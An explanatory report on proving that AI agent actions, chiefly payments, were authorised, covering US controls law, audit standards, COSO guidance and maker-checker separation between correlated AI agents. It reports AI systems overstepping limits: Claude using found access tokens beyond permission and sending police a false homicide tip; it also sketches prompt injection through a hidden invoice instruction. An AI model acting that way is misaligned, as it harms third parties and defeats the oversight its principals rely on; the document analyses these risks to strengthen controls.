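# What regulators and auditors should require as proof that AI agent actions were authorised

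## What has to be proved when an AI agent acts for someone?

An AI agent is software in which a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, chooses actions and carries them out through other software. Companies use agents to pay invoices, post accounting entries and send messages, and consumers use them to buy goods. Most of these actions are never questioned, but some are disputed and auditors select others to examine. Someone then has to show that a person with the right to permit the action had permitted it.

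When an employee makes a payment, the proof of authorisation is usually a record such as a signature or an entry in an approvals system. Agents make proof harder because of how people instruct them. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which sets standards for online login, contrasts agents with ordinary programs. In an ordinary program, a click on a button clearly shows what the user wanted, and an auditor can find it later. An agent may instead receive a scanned invoice with a voice command, or a long email thread with one line of instruction on top, and the model has to infer both the task and the limits of the permission.

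Users also tend to state a goal and leave the steps to the agent. Zhou and Zhang (2026) point out in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* that two routes to the same goal can involve different files and services, and that permission for one route does not necessarily cover the other. Completing a task, even well, therefore does not prove that the agent stayed within its permission.

### How an agent acts

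The language model at the centre of an agent only produces text. A program around it, called the harness, turns some of that text into actions. The harness sends the model its instructions, a list of tools (such as one that sends an email and one that releases a payment), and a description of the values each tool needs. To make a payment, the model writes a tool call, which is a short structured message that names the tool and fills in the values. The harness passes the call to the payment system and returns the result to the model, which writes its next step. A long task can take hundreds of these rounds.

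A call's action details are the values that determine what it does. For a payment, they include the payee, the account number and the amount; for an email, the recipient and any attached file. The harness usually records all this as well.

Many tools are thin layers over existing interfaces for ordinary software, so any checks those interfaces make also apply to agents. The layer connecting models to tools has been weaker. The initial design of the Model Context Protocol, which South describes as the leading standard for making these connections, included no authentication. Its developers began adding it after users objected.

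The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts. Zhou and Zhang use the word more broadly, for any party that can hold rights in a system, including agents. A mandate is the principal's instruction to the agent, including its limits. It can be a standing instruction to pay approved invoices or a one-off request to buy a particular train ticket.

### Identity, authentication, authorisation and accountability

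These four words often stand in for one another in discussions of agents, and a dispute can turn on the difference.

Proving identity means showing which agent acted. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) uses an invented story to show how hard this can be. A phone's owner taps "Yes" to an offer of a faster internet connection. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself, which consult agents from other companies, and three months later the FBI arrives because the house has been using a defence contractor's network. By then some of the agents no longer exist. The agent that approved a routing is known only by a build number, and no company claims that agent. Several others report that they stayed within the owner's settings.

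Authentication is proof of identity, which an agent typically supplies by presenting a secret key or token. When an agent acts for a user, South says the service has two separate jobs. It must check that the software is what it claims to be, and it must also check who the user is and record what that user meant to delegate. In many deployments, the service cannot tell the agent's actions from the user's, so its records don't show which of them did what.

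Here, authorisation means permission for an action, given by someone entitled to give it. Financial regulators also use the word for a firm's licence to do business, which is a largely separate matter. A fully licensed bank can still send a payment that no customer permitted.

Accountability concerns who answers for the result. Arbel and colleagues call the tie between each AI action and some human principal "thin" identity, and compare it to the rules that require banks to identify their customers. They treat this tie as a necessary first step, after which the law may or may not hold that human liable. A company can therefore be accountable for an action it did not authorise. If it leaves its agent's keys where a thief can find them, it may have to answer for a payment that nobody in the company permitted.

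### One payment, five questions

In a hypothetical case, a manufacturer uses an AI agent to pay its suppliers. The agent may pay approved invoices up to €50,000. It pays €48,200 to a supplier against an approved invoice. Two days before the payment, someone changed that supplier's bank details in the manufacturer's files.

To prove that the payment was authorised, the manufacturer has to answer five questions:

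1. Who gave the permission?
2. Was that person entitled to give it?
3. What did the permission cover?
4. Was it valid at the time of the action?
5. Did this particular action fall within it?

An auditor who asks for proof will probably first receive a list of access rights, the settings that determine which accounts can use which functions. The list shows that the agent's account could release payments of up to €50,000. This is useful because a payment of €60,000 would immediately look wrong, but it leaves most of the five questions unanswered.

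The list may name the IT administrator who set up the account as the person who gave permission. Administrators normally carry out someone else's decision, which is recorded, if at all, in an email, a ticket or a set of minutes. Whether the decision-maker was entitled to make it depends on another document, the company's rules on who may commit how much of its money. Zhou and Zhang describe the authority granted to an agent as part of the user's own authority, within the limits of the organisation's policy. On that view, a manager who may approve only €25,000 cannot authorise an agent to commit €50,000, even if the payment system allows it.

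The scope of the permission is harder to determine than it looks. The settings capture the €50,000, but the word "approved" refers to a status in the invoice system, which the payment system may never check. The rule also does not mention changed bank details. It permits a class of payments but does not individually authorise this one, so someone still has to show that this payment belongs to the class.

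A printout of today's settings doesn't show what the agent was permitted to do last Thursday. The auditor also needs a dated history that shows when the permission began, whether anyone narrowed or withdrew it, and what it allowed when the agent made the payment. A grant would supply much of this history. Strictly, a grant is a recorded permission that comes from a system outside the agent's control and states who may do what and until when. But a permission can stop being valid before its expiry date if circumstances change. Zhou and Zhang describe an assistant with a message waiting in a queue. If the contact changes before the message goes out, the approval for it may no longer hold. Similarly, if the manufacturer's approver signed off the invoice before the bank details changed, the approver agreed to pay the supplier at the old account.

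The remaining question is whether the action fits the permission. The amount is under the limit, and the supplier's name and the invoice number match, but the account number differs from the one on file at the start of the week. The supplier may have switched banks, and a clerk may have confirmed this by calling a known number. Or a fraudster may have written in, posing as the supplier, and received the €48,200. The list of access rights would be the same in both cases. Records showing who changed the supplier's file, on what evidence and with what authority could distinguish them. That change also needed permission, so the five questions apply to it as much as to the payment.

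Following the company's own supplier file does not prove that the agent was authorised to pay. Zhou and Zhang distinguish information that may inform a decision from a source that has the authority to approve one. A trusted directory can help an agent identify the permitted recipient, but it cannot permit the agent to send anything. Similarly, the supplier file provided an account number, but a person still had to approve the payment.

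In practice, too, AI agents have had access without permission. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), a report by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, includes cases in which Claude worked around a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee. In one of them, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 looked through the configuration of a local government's property map, found access tokens that still worked, and used them to send requests directly to the server behind the map. Checking the tokens alone could not have revealed that nobody had given the model permission to use them, because the tokens were genuine.

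### Logs and evidence

A log is a record that software writes as it runs, usually with one dated entry for each event. Evidence is broader and includes anything that helps someone who was not there decide between conflicting accounts of what happened. A log can be evidence, and so can a bank statement or a clerk's note of a telephone call. A log's value as evidence depends largely on two properties.

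Integrity means that nobody has changed the entries since the software wrote them, and completeness means that the software recorded every relevant event. The two are easy to confuse because "tamper-proof" seems to cover both. Suppose the manufacturer's agent makes 401 payments in a month, but its harness records only 400 of them and then seals the file with a cryptographic code that would expose any later edit. An auditor would find the seal intact, and nothing in the file would show that a payment was missing. A file can also be complete but lack integrity, if all 401 entries are there but someone has since altered an amount.

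Neither property makes a log entry true. A line that reads "invoice approved" may reproduce a status from the invoice system, or it may only repeat what the model wrote. Another reason for caution is that the harness, which passes on the agent's tool calls, usually also writes the log.

Even a perfect log of an agent's actions may not prove that a payment was authorised. It would record the account number, the amount and the exact time of the payment, but to answer the fifth question an auditor must compare those details with the permission. That permission comes from people and documents that the agent's log may not cover. A complete log of the payables agent's actions, for example, might not show whether the manager had €50,000 of authority to delegate.

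### The Philadelphia tip

At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. Anthropic had been running an automated test in which the model invented example tasks on randomly selected web pages and then performed them, and one of the pages had the police department's tip form. As Bot Mutiny recounts, the model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page, although the page contained no description. The model left the name and contact fields empty and submitted the form.

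Anthropic's instructions barred the model from logging in, opening accounts, buying anything, typing in personal data and making destructive submissions. By the company's own account, which Bot Mutiny quotes, "the instructions did not rule out form submissions". Yet Anthropic classes the case as one in which Claude submitted a sensitive form "when it should not have". Both statements can be true only if an action can lack permission even though no rule forbids it. That seems right, but it makes authorisation hard to prove afterwards, because a mandate made up of prohibitions does not specify what is allowed. A defender of the model's conduct could argue that anything not on the list was allowed, and a critic could answer that nobody had told the model it might make statements to the police. The instructions do not settle the argument. Entitlement is also a problem, because it is hard to see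 who at Anthropic could have had the right to permit a false statement to a homicide inquiry, whatever the instructions said.

According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), Anthropic discovered the submission on 28 September, 72 days after the event. It then shut down the testing process and added a validation step for future tests. The police say the company alerted them on 7 October; a note in Anthropic's report gives 8 October. The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable.

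The practical harm was small. The website had marked the tip as spam, and it never reached the centre that vets such information. But Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police did not know of the incident until Anthropic told them. They then searched the website's tip records and found the entry, which had been there since July without a sender's name.

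## What do US financial controls rules accept as proof of authorisation?

Companies with shares listed in the United States have had a legal duty to control the authorisation of their transactions since Congress passed the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act in 1977. Under section 13(b)(2)(B) of the Securities Exchange Act, set out in the U.S. Code's *Foreign Corrupt Practices Act 15 USC 78m* (2020), a company must have internal accounting controls that give "reasonable assurances" that its transactions and access to its assets follow "management's general or specific authorization". The company must also record transactions well enough to prepare its accounts, and regularly compare the assets on its books with those it actually has.

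A specific authorisation permits one identified action, such as the purchase of a particular building. A general authorisation permits a class of actions within set limits, such as paying approved invoices of up to €50,000. Either is enough under the statute, so US controls law does not require a human to approve each payment an AI agent makes. Management can authorise a class of payments in advance, as long as the company's controls give reasonable assurance that the agent makes only those payments.

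Authorisation includes any conditions attached to it. JD Supra's *Called to Account* describes an order by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, against a company that had bought back its own shares. The board had authorised buybacks only through trading plans that complied with Rule 10b5-1, which protects traders who commit to their trades in advance. The plans contained "accordion" clauses, and the SEC found that the company had breached the controls provision because it had no reasonable procedure for checking whether those clauses complied with the rule. Nobody doubted that the board had authorised buybacks. A company whose AI agent may pay only "approved" invoices is in a similar position if no system checks that the invoices have been approved.

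Lawyers dispute how broadly the provision applies. The law firm Mayer Brown (2017) argues that words such as "transactions" and "assets" confine it to accounting. Financier Worldwide's *The SEC’s ‘Swiss Army statute’* finds little support in the text, the legislative history or the case law for the SEC's broader reading. On the narrow reading, the provision covers an agent's payment to a supplier but not a false tip it sends to the police, or many of the emails, form submissions and data requests that agents send.

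### From the company's duty to the auditor's opinion

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 made senior managers answer for a company's controls over financial reporting. Section 302 requires the chief executive and chief financial officer to certify the company's periodic reports. Section 404 (*15 USC 7262*) requires each annual report to include management's assessment of whether those controls were effective at the end of the year. At larger companies, an outside auditor must also give its own opinion on the controls.

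Managers and auditors need a common standard for judging whether controls are effective. Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI* describes the COSO framework as the one companies use most. COSO, the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission, is a joint project of five US accounting and finance bodies. Its 2013 framework groups 17 principles under five components: control environment, risk assessment, control activities, information and communication, and monitoring. The principles on assigning authority and controlling technology probably matter most for authorisation.

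Auditors follow rules set by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Sarbanes-Oxley created. *AS 2201*, the PCAOB's standard for audits of internal control, defines such control as including reasonable assurance that a company spends money only as its management and directors have authorised. The auditor has to understand how the company initiates, authorises, processes and records transactions. This often involves a walkthrough, in which the auditor follows one transaction from its origin to the accounts, using the same documents and systems as the staff.

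The resulting opinion covers the control system as a whole on one date. A control can count as effective without working every time, and auditors need not search for weaknesses too small to cause a material misstatement, meaning an error large enough to matter to investors. In a large company, they may never examine a payment of €48,200. A clean opinion therefore gives some assurance about payments in general, but someone who disputes a particular payment needs the records for that payment.

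### The records behind one approved payment

Suppose the manufacturer that paid €48,200 to a supplier has shares listed in New York, and that a manager rather than an agent approved the payment. An auditor who selected it would typically collect these records:

| Record | What the auditor can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Authority matrix | How much each post-holder may approve, and so whether this manager was entitled to approve €48,200 |
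| Approver's identity | Which person's login gave the approval |
| Timestamp | Whether the approval came before the payment, and while the manager still held the post |
| Supporting documents | What the manager agreed to pay for and to whom, from the purchase order, invoice and delivery note |
| Access settings | Whether anyone else could have released the payment or used the manager's account |
| Change records | Who altered the supplier's bank details, the approval limit or the software, and with whose permission |

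The weight of each record depends on where it came from. Under *AS 1105*, the PCAOB's standard on audit evidence, evidence from a knowledgeable source outside the company generally counts for more than evidence from the company's own files. Originals count for more than copies, and auditors should prefer evidence they obtain themselves. A statement that the bank sends straight to the auditor is therefore better evidence of the receiving account than a printout from the manufacturer's accounts department. When the company produced the record, the auditor must test either its accuracy and completeness or the controls over them.

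In AS 2201, the PCAOB also ranks auditors' tests of controls from weakest to strongest: asking staff, watching them work, inspecting documents and performing the control again. Answers from staff alone are not enough to show that a control works, and an agent's explanation of why it paid an invoice seems to deserve no more weight than a clerk's.

Paragraph .10A, a recent addition to AS 1105, could matter a good deal for agents. It covers electronic information that a company received from outside and then gave to its auditor, such as a supplier's emailed invoice. According to the PCAOB (2025), it applies to financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025. The auditor has to find out where the information came from and how the company processed it, and then test either the information for changes or the company's controls over it. If an agent copies the invoice's values into a form,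 the form is a processed version, and the auditor will probably want the original too. The PCAOB does not expect auditors to be experts in authenticating documents, so a convincing forged letter about new bank details could pass if nothing else looked wrong.

### Why auditors can test an automated control once

Software has approved routine payments since long before AI agents existed. A payment system might compare each invoice with the purchase order and the delivery note, and block the payment if they differ. If the program applies fixed rules, an auditor gains little by checking hundreds of payments, because one test of each kind of case shows how the program will handle the next case of that kind.

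The PCAOB builds on this with a method called benchmarking. The auditor tests an automated control once to establish a baseline. In later years, the auditor may skip the test and conclude that the control still works, provided they verify that the program has not changed and the company's general controls over IT are effective. The auditor must keep testing those general controls, which govern who can change programs, who can access them and how the computers run. Without them, a programmer could loosen the matching rule in March and restore it in November, and the auditor would find the same program in December as the year before.

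When deciding whether benchmarking suits a control, the auditor should consider whether the control corresponds to a defined program, how often that program changes, and whether there is a reliable report of compilation dates, which show when programmers last built the running software. The control also depends on the program's data, since a program that calculates interest will give wrong results if its table of rates is wrong. The baseline can also become outdated. The PCAOB gives the example of a control whose designers assumed that a file would contain only positive amounts. That control stops working once someone posts credits to the account.

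AS 2201 generally treats an automated control as lower risk than one that depends on a person, provided the general controls work. Lower-risk controls need less testing, so companies that use agents have an incentive to call the agents automated controls.

### Does the argument hold for an agent?

The manufacturer might replace its matching program with an agent that reads the three documents and decides whether they agree. Testing the agent once would be enough only if the assumptions behind benchmarking still held.

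Unlike a fixed program, an agent may give different results for the same input. COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (2026) calls generative AI "probabilistic, not deterministic" and advises companies to treat its outputs as claims that need validation. If an agent wrongly approves one invoice in 200, a test on a single randomly chosen invoice will miss the fault 99.5% of the time. Performing the control again is also less informative for an agent than for a fixed program. The auditor can match the documents by hand to check the agent's answer, but running the agent again doesn't show how it behaved the first time.

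The PCAOB says it allows benchmarking because fully automated controls are generally free of breakdowns due to human failure. That is true of an agent only in the narrow sense that it doesn't get tired. A language model can still misread an unusual invoice much as a clerk can.

Another premise is that the auditor can identify the program. The old matching rule was code with a compilation date, but the agent's decisions depend on its model, prompt, tools and retrieved data, and a change to any of these can change the result. The auditor could use a compilation date to check, at most, whether the harness (the code that runs the model) had changed.

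Vendors make the problem worse. The PCAOB considers benchmarking especially effective for purchased software when the vendor doesn't let customers modify the source code, because changes are then unlikely. Customers usually can't modify a model that runs on a vendor's servers either, but the vendor can, and COSO warns that models and settings sometimes change without visible notice. The Center for Audit Quality, a US body for public company auditors, also warns of "invisible AI" inside everyday accounting systems, which can alter how work is routed and reviewed and what the evidence looks like (CAQ, 2026). An auditor could therefore rely on last year's test of a fixed program that now includes a language model.

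When an outside firm runs the whole agent, the company's auditor may use a report from the outside firm's auditor. Under AS 2201, that report is evidence that controls worked only if it includes tests of their operation. If much time has passed since those tests, the company's auditor must ask whether the controls have changed.

The premise about data is also weak for an agent. An auditor can check a table of interest rates line by line, but an agent reads free text, which can contain instructions. In a prompt injection attack, for example, someone might hide an instruction in an invoice to treat it as approved. A new document can therefore change how the agent applies the rule, as well as supplying the facts. Only the premise about general controls largely holds, because a company can restrict who edits a prompt just as it restricts who edits a program.

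People are inconsistent too, and auditors have coped by checking samples of their approvals. They could reasonably treat an agent's judgement as a manual control and sample it throughout the year. But AS 2201 also requires the auditor to determine whether the person performing a control has the necessary authority and competence, and an agent has no post in the authority matrix. The auditor would have to look for authority in the person who gave the agent its mandate, and for competence in the tests the company ran before using it. An agent's error can also affect more transactions than a clerk's, which is usually confined to that clerk's invoices. In one of COSO's examples, a single wrong currency setting caused an AI reconciliation tool to flag many matches as exceptions and delayed the month-end close by two days.

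One-time testing still works for fixed checks outside the model. If the payment system itself blocks payments above €50,000, an auditor can benchmark that block even if the agent behaves erratically. But the check covers only the rules someone has written into it.

### What COSO wants companies to record

In its February 2026 guidance on generative AI, COSO recommends that each AI tool have a named owner with the authority to change it. Companies should manage prompts, thresholds and data connections like other controlled settings, with a version history, approvals and a way to undo changes. Where the effects are significant, they should keep enough records for an investigation, such as logs of prompts, outputs and system messages, along with the model version, its parameters and any plugins. For agents that coordinate multi-step tasks, COSO also recommends running simulations before any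 change to how work is routed and having more than one person approve the change.

In an example close to the manufacturer's case, an agent reconciles accounts and may post an entry itself only when its confidence in the match exceeds a validated threshold and no policy exception applies. All other entries go to a person. Changing the threshold requires approval from several people, logged evidence and a check on a sample of later postings.

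This is a general authorisation that an auditor can use, because it has a defined class, a limit and a record of who changed the limit. The weak point is the confidence score. An auditor can benchmark the comparison between a score and a threshold, which is simple arithmetic, but if the model produces the score, it helps determine whether its own work stays within the limit. A threshold that the company validated for one version of the model may be too low for the next.

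COSO also says that a company relies on AI when management uses AI output as part of its evidence that a control over financial reporting works. If AI matches journal entries to documents and a manager approves the posting from that output alone, the company is relying on AI. If an employee redoes the match for some or all of the items and documents the approval, the company is not relying on AI. Whether the employee actually did the check is a separate problem. A company that relies on AI should document the prompt, configuration and model version, explain its sampling, resolve exceptions and keep sufficient evidence.

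A company might argue that an agent that only makes payments falls outside this definition, because making a payment is not a control. That argument would be hard to defend if the agent also decides which invoices qualify for payment.

COSO's guidance on generative AI is not binding. KPMG's *COSO releases GenAI roadmap* (2026) stresses that the guidance neither updates the 2013 framework nor provides a complete set of controls, and it calls reliance on AI an emerging topic. KPMG also notes that companies will need to validate the logs and confidence scores themselves.

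COSO suggests that the definition of a control failure may have to change. An AI system would have to stay within tolerances for accuracy, data leakage and other measures, rather than pass or fail. This is sensible for accuracy, and auditors already accept some deviation in human controls. It works less well for authorisation. If an agent stays within its mandate in 99.8% of payments, its controls may be good enough for financial reporting, but the other 0.2% of payments are still unauthorised.

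### Do the existing standards suffice?

SEC staff have so far preferred to rely on existing rules. Thomson Reuters' *SEC staff eye AI reminders not prescriptive rules for financial reporting* (2026) quotes Michal Dusza, a deputy chief accountant at the SEC, who said in June that the pace of change made it hard to write anything "prescriptive or definitive". Dusza pointed companies to COSO's framework and the SEC's existing guidance on internal control. A year earlier, Bloomberg Law's *SEC Cautions Companies on Risks AI Poses to Financial Reporting* (2025) reported that Anita Doutt, then an acting deputy chief accountant, named the ability to retrace an algorithm's steps as a key safeguard.

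The PCAOB is at an earlier stage. Deloitte's *PCAOB Releases Update on Standard-Setting Priorities* (2026) lists a research project on what the board may need to do about technology-based tools, including those that companies use to prepare their accounts. Technology and AI were a main theme of the 71 comment letters on the board's priorities, according to Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB unveils draft strategic plan for 2026-2030, seeks public feedback*. Hagy's *PCAOB updates agenda after comment period* (2026) reports that the board updated its agendas on 1 October. The amendments to AS 2201 that take effect on 15 December 2026 change a paragraph on planning and add one at the end, but leave the text on benchmarking as it is.

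CalCPA's *AI standard setting regulation in audit part 1* describes audit firms that use AI on the assumption that existing standards permit it, which the PCAOB has not formally confirmed. Inspectors have nonetheless applied those standards. They faulted firms that used AI to find unusual journal entries without documenting how they had calibrated the algorithm or what data it used, regardless of whether the results were correct. A company could expect similar treatment if its agent paid the right supplier but the company could not show the basis for the payment. However, one PCAOB board member has warned that excessive demands for documentation could make AI harder to defend than manual sampling.

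The strongest doubts about the current rules come from their supporters. Financial Executives International (FEI), an association of senior finance managers and one of COSO's sponsors, considers COSO's framework and Sarbanes-Oxley "sound". But FEI's *AI Is In Your Financial Processes. Are Your Internal Controls Ready?* adds that neither was designed for AI systems that make or validate financial reporting decisions, and that the usual model assumes a human reviewer and a human approver. Bacudo (2026), in *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors*, reports that October guidance from the American Institute of CPAs, the accountants' professional body, distinguishes AI from standard automation and explains how the difference may affect an auditor's risk assessment.

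FEI proposes testing what AI systems produce, because their inner workings are hard to audit. Its suggested methods are human oversight, performance tests, comparisons between models and continuous data analysis, alone or in combination. These are reasonable ways to find wrong entries, but most don't check whether the agent had permission to act. Two models may both classify an invoice as genuine and its amount as correct, even though the company has no record that anyone with the authority to do so allowed the agent to pay it.

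The defenders of the existing rules seem right that the objectives set for companies still work when an AI agent makes payments. "General or specific authorization" covers those payments, and nothing in Sarbanes-Oxley requires a person to carry out the transaction. Their case is weaker for the testing methods, which still divide controls into manual controls and those run by fixed programs.

### What carries over to agents

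An auditor could ask for the same six records if an agent had made the €48,200 payment. The approver would be the manager who gave the agent its mandate, and the authority matrix would have to show that this manager could delegate payments of that size. The company would also need a record that connects the payment to the mandate, because the manager would not have seen the invoice. Under AS 1105, the auditor would still prefer evidence from outside sources and original documents.

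Benchmarking needs to change. The PCAOB could state that auditors may use it for fixed checks outside the model but not for the model's decisions. Auditors should sample those decisions during the year and test them again after a significant change. Change records would have to cover the model, prompt, tools and data connections, and the company should be able to tell which versions were in use for any given payment. The requirement that a person have authority and competence also needs an official interpretation for agents, preferably one that always leads back to a named human.

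Materiality is harder to adapt, because it serves the purpose of the audit. Investors can tolerate a few unauthorised payments of €48,200 in a company with billions in sales. But the company that lost the money, or the supplier still waiting for it, will want proof for each payment. Companies therefore need to keep these records even for payments that financial auditors are unlikely to select.

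## Does separating maker from checker work when both are AI agents?

An approval proves little if the agent that made the payment could also have produced the approval. Companies guard against this with segregation of duties, the rule that no one person or system may both make and approve the same transaction. In its full form, different people initiate a transaction, approve it, record it and hold the money or goods. A clerk who invents a supplier then needs an accomplice to get the invoice paid, and a mistake goes through only if a second person also misses it. US federal agencies follow the same rule, which the Government Accountability Office's *Federal Internal Control Standards* lists among its control activities.

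The manufacturer could copy this arrangement by having one agent prepare payments and another approve them. Whether the second agent adds any protection depends on what the two have in common.

### How the separation breaks down

An agent can hold several duties. Uniqus Consultech's *Controlling the Agentic Finance Function* (2026) warns that an orchestrating agent, which sequences the work of other agents, can hold all four unless the system's design prevents it. A company may not notice, because a user access review doesn't by itself show what an agent can do through its tools. If the manufacturer's payables agent could both edit the supplier file and release payments, a fraudster would need to fool only that agent, with one email about new bank details.

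KPMG's *Agentic AI workflows in financial reporting* (2026) also describes separate roles merging into one process, and adds that shared service accounts weaken the audit trail. When maker and checker use the same login, the approval record can't show which of them approved.

Giving each agent a narrow role removes the conflict of duties within each system, but the conflict can reappear across the chain of agents. *Where agentic AI breaks enterprise controls and how to close the gap* (Acciarri and Sullivan, 2026), written for the accounting firm PwC, describes an unnamed technology company with agents in four business systems. One agent closed deals, another posted the revenue, a third bought outside services and a fourth updated sales commissions. Every access review passed, and nobody saw a problem for nine months. An internal audit then found 87 cases in which the commission exceeded the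 profit on the deal.

No agent in that story approved its own work, but the company lacked a review of each deal as a whole. The same gap can hide a real conflict of duties. One of the manufacturer's agents might update supplier details, another match invoices and a third release payments, all on instructions from one orchestrator. Each system would record a permitted action by a permitted agent, even though a single deceived orchestrator had completed the fraud. Acciarri and Sullivan therefore ask whether companies evaluate segregation of duties "at the transaction-chain level across platforms" or only for each identity within each system. Few access reports contain enough information to answer that, since each covers one system.

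Even properly separated roles can fail if maker and checker run on the same language model. In a team of people, as KPMG notes, different perspectives act as a natural check, whereas one flaw in a shared model can affect every agent at once. If an invoice contains a hidden instruction that fools the agent preparing the payment, the same text may well fool the agent approving it, so the attacker would not need an accomplice.

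### The arithmetic of a second check

Suppose that two agents examine every invoice, and each lets through a fraction p of the invoices the company should not pay. If their misses are independent, both miss a bad invoice with probability p². If the misses are related, with correlation r, the probability is:

both miss = p² + r·p(1 − p)

The second term is the covariance of two yes-or-no outcomes that have the same probability. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) uses this relation to define the correlation between two checks by AI models. The correlation is 0 when one agent's misses are unrelated to the other's, and 1 when the two always miss the same invoices.

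If each agent misses 5% of bad invoices (p = 5%), one agent would let through 500 out of 10,000. Adding a second agent would reduce that to 25 if their errors were independent, but only to about 263 if their errors were correlated at r = 0.5. The second agent would then cut the number of missed invoices by about half, while a company that assumed independence would expect a 95% cut. At that correlation, once the first agent has missed an invoice, the chance that the second misses it too rises from 5% to 52.5%.

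Each additional check of the same kind helps less, because the errors that pass the early checks are the ones later checks are most likely to miss. Han simulated a set of answers, half of them wrong, with checks that each missed 30% of errors and had a correlation of 0.3. After five checks, 4.7% of the accepted answers were wrong, about 20 times the 0.24% expected if the checks were independent. If there are errors that every model in a family misses, no number of checks from that family will remove them.

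### How similar are the errors of different models?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, answered by 71 models, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with one third if they had chosen at random. This percentage is not the r in the formula, because it covers only questions that both models got wrong. It matters when a checker works out its own answer and compares it with the maker's, because two identical wrong answers look like confirmation. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies, so better models may make fewer errors but gain less from checking one another.

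*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured r directly. Nine models from seven families judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. The panel carried about as much information as 2.2 independent votes, compared with 5.8 for human annotators.

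Changing supplier makes less difference than a buyer might hope. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 15 models on a mix of questions and found an average correlation of 0.53 between models from the same provider and 0.46 between models from different providers. On a harder set the gap almost disappeared, at 0.40 against 0.38. Putting these values into the formula gives:

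| Models compared | Correlation of errors | Both miss, if each misses 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Least similar pair in Kohli | 0.16 | 1.0% |
| Average pair in Kohli | 0.39 | 2.1% |
| Different providers in Chen, mixed questions | 0.46 | 2.4% |
| Same provider in Chen, mixed questions | 0.53 | 2.8% |
| Most similar pair in Kohli | 0.60 | 3.1% |

The last column is only a guide, because neither study tested payments. Kohli's models were also wrong on about a third of the items, and the correlation may be different for agents that miss 5% of bad invoices.

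In *Bank-World*, Rupawalla (2026) tested recent models from four companies on 50 simulated banking tasks, with eight attempts per model at each task. In one task, 27 of the 32 attempts charged a customer twice for the same fees, and every model made the mistake in at least five of its eight attempts. In another, Gemini and Grok paid three partners the same wrong amounts in 15 of their 16 combined attempts, while Claude Opus and GPT-6.1 Sol allocated the money correctly every time. Rupawalla tested the models as makers, and checking figures may be easier than producing them. Still, a Grok checker that recalculated Gemini's wrong allocation would probably have confirmed it, whereas an Opus checker would probably have objected.

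There is also some evidence that models are especially poor judges of their own work. *Verification Mirage* (2026) had six models assess wrong answers to questions about medical images, without revealing which model had written each answer. Models were more likely to accept a wrong answer if it was their own, even after allowing for how lenient each model was in general.

### Agents that check less in a team

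The formula treats p as fixed, which assumes an agent checks equally well alone and alongside others. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) gives reason to doubt that. The researchers compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The program was supposed to catch 95% of cases and keep costs below a limit, but the researchers set the numbers so that no program could do both. They ran each arrangement about 30 times per model.

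With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught by the teams' programs was 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by the single agent's programs. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and five points or less for the two least capable. Capability did not predict the gap on a second task, a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on that task, at three points.

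The transcripts of the sepsis task suggest why. Agents in teams tested the finished program less often than single agents, found harmful results less often and were less likely to try to fix those they found. In a regression, these three behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap, although the link was much weaker for the news recommender. Adding reviewers did not reliably help, even when they were told to focus on safety. The researchers tried dedicated reviewers, programmers who reviewed one another and review by the manager.

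These were software tasks with one company's models, so the size of the effect may be different for payments. But even a small effect could cancel the benefit of a second agent. If working in a pair raised each agent's miss rate from 5% to 10%, with r still at 0.5, 5.5% of bad invoices would get past both agents, compared with 5% for one agent working alone.

The most reliable arrangement combined a written safety specification with a named safety lead, an agent responsible for the whole system. Companies can't copy it directly, because the safety lead could change any file, and in a payments process that would make it both maker and checker. A safer version would make the checker responsible for the whole payment and let it block the payment but not edit it.

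### Which remedies help?

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 code samples, tutorials and presentation scripts written by a Claude model. Two reviews by the same Claude model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. However, the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come as much from GPT-5.4 being a stronger reviewer as from using a different model. A cheaper model from another company did no better than same-model review.

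It also matters which two models are paired as maker and checker. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini on 62 tasks, but correlations of 0.85 to 0.95 within a cluster of eight other models. A company therefore needs to measure the correlation for its own pair, on its own kind of work. Taking a vote among more models is a poor substitute. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

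**Fixed rules** written in ordinary code do not share a language model's blind spots. In *FinVerify* (Guan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a language model extracted figures and their sources from financial answers, and fixed rules then accepted the answer, rejected it or abstained. On answers based on companies' SEC filings, 97.0% of the decisions were right, against 58.0% for an AI judge, and the rules accepted only one wrong answer in 596 decisions. However, the rules abstained more often, and someone else has to resolve those cases. Their advantage in precision also shrank when they had only a passage and a table to check against.

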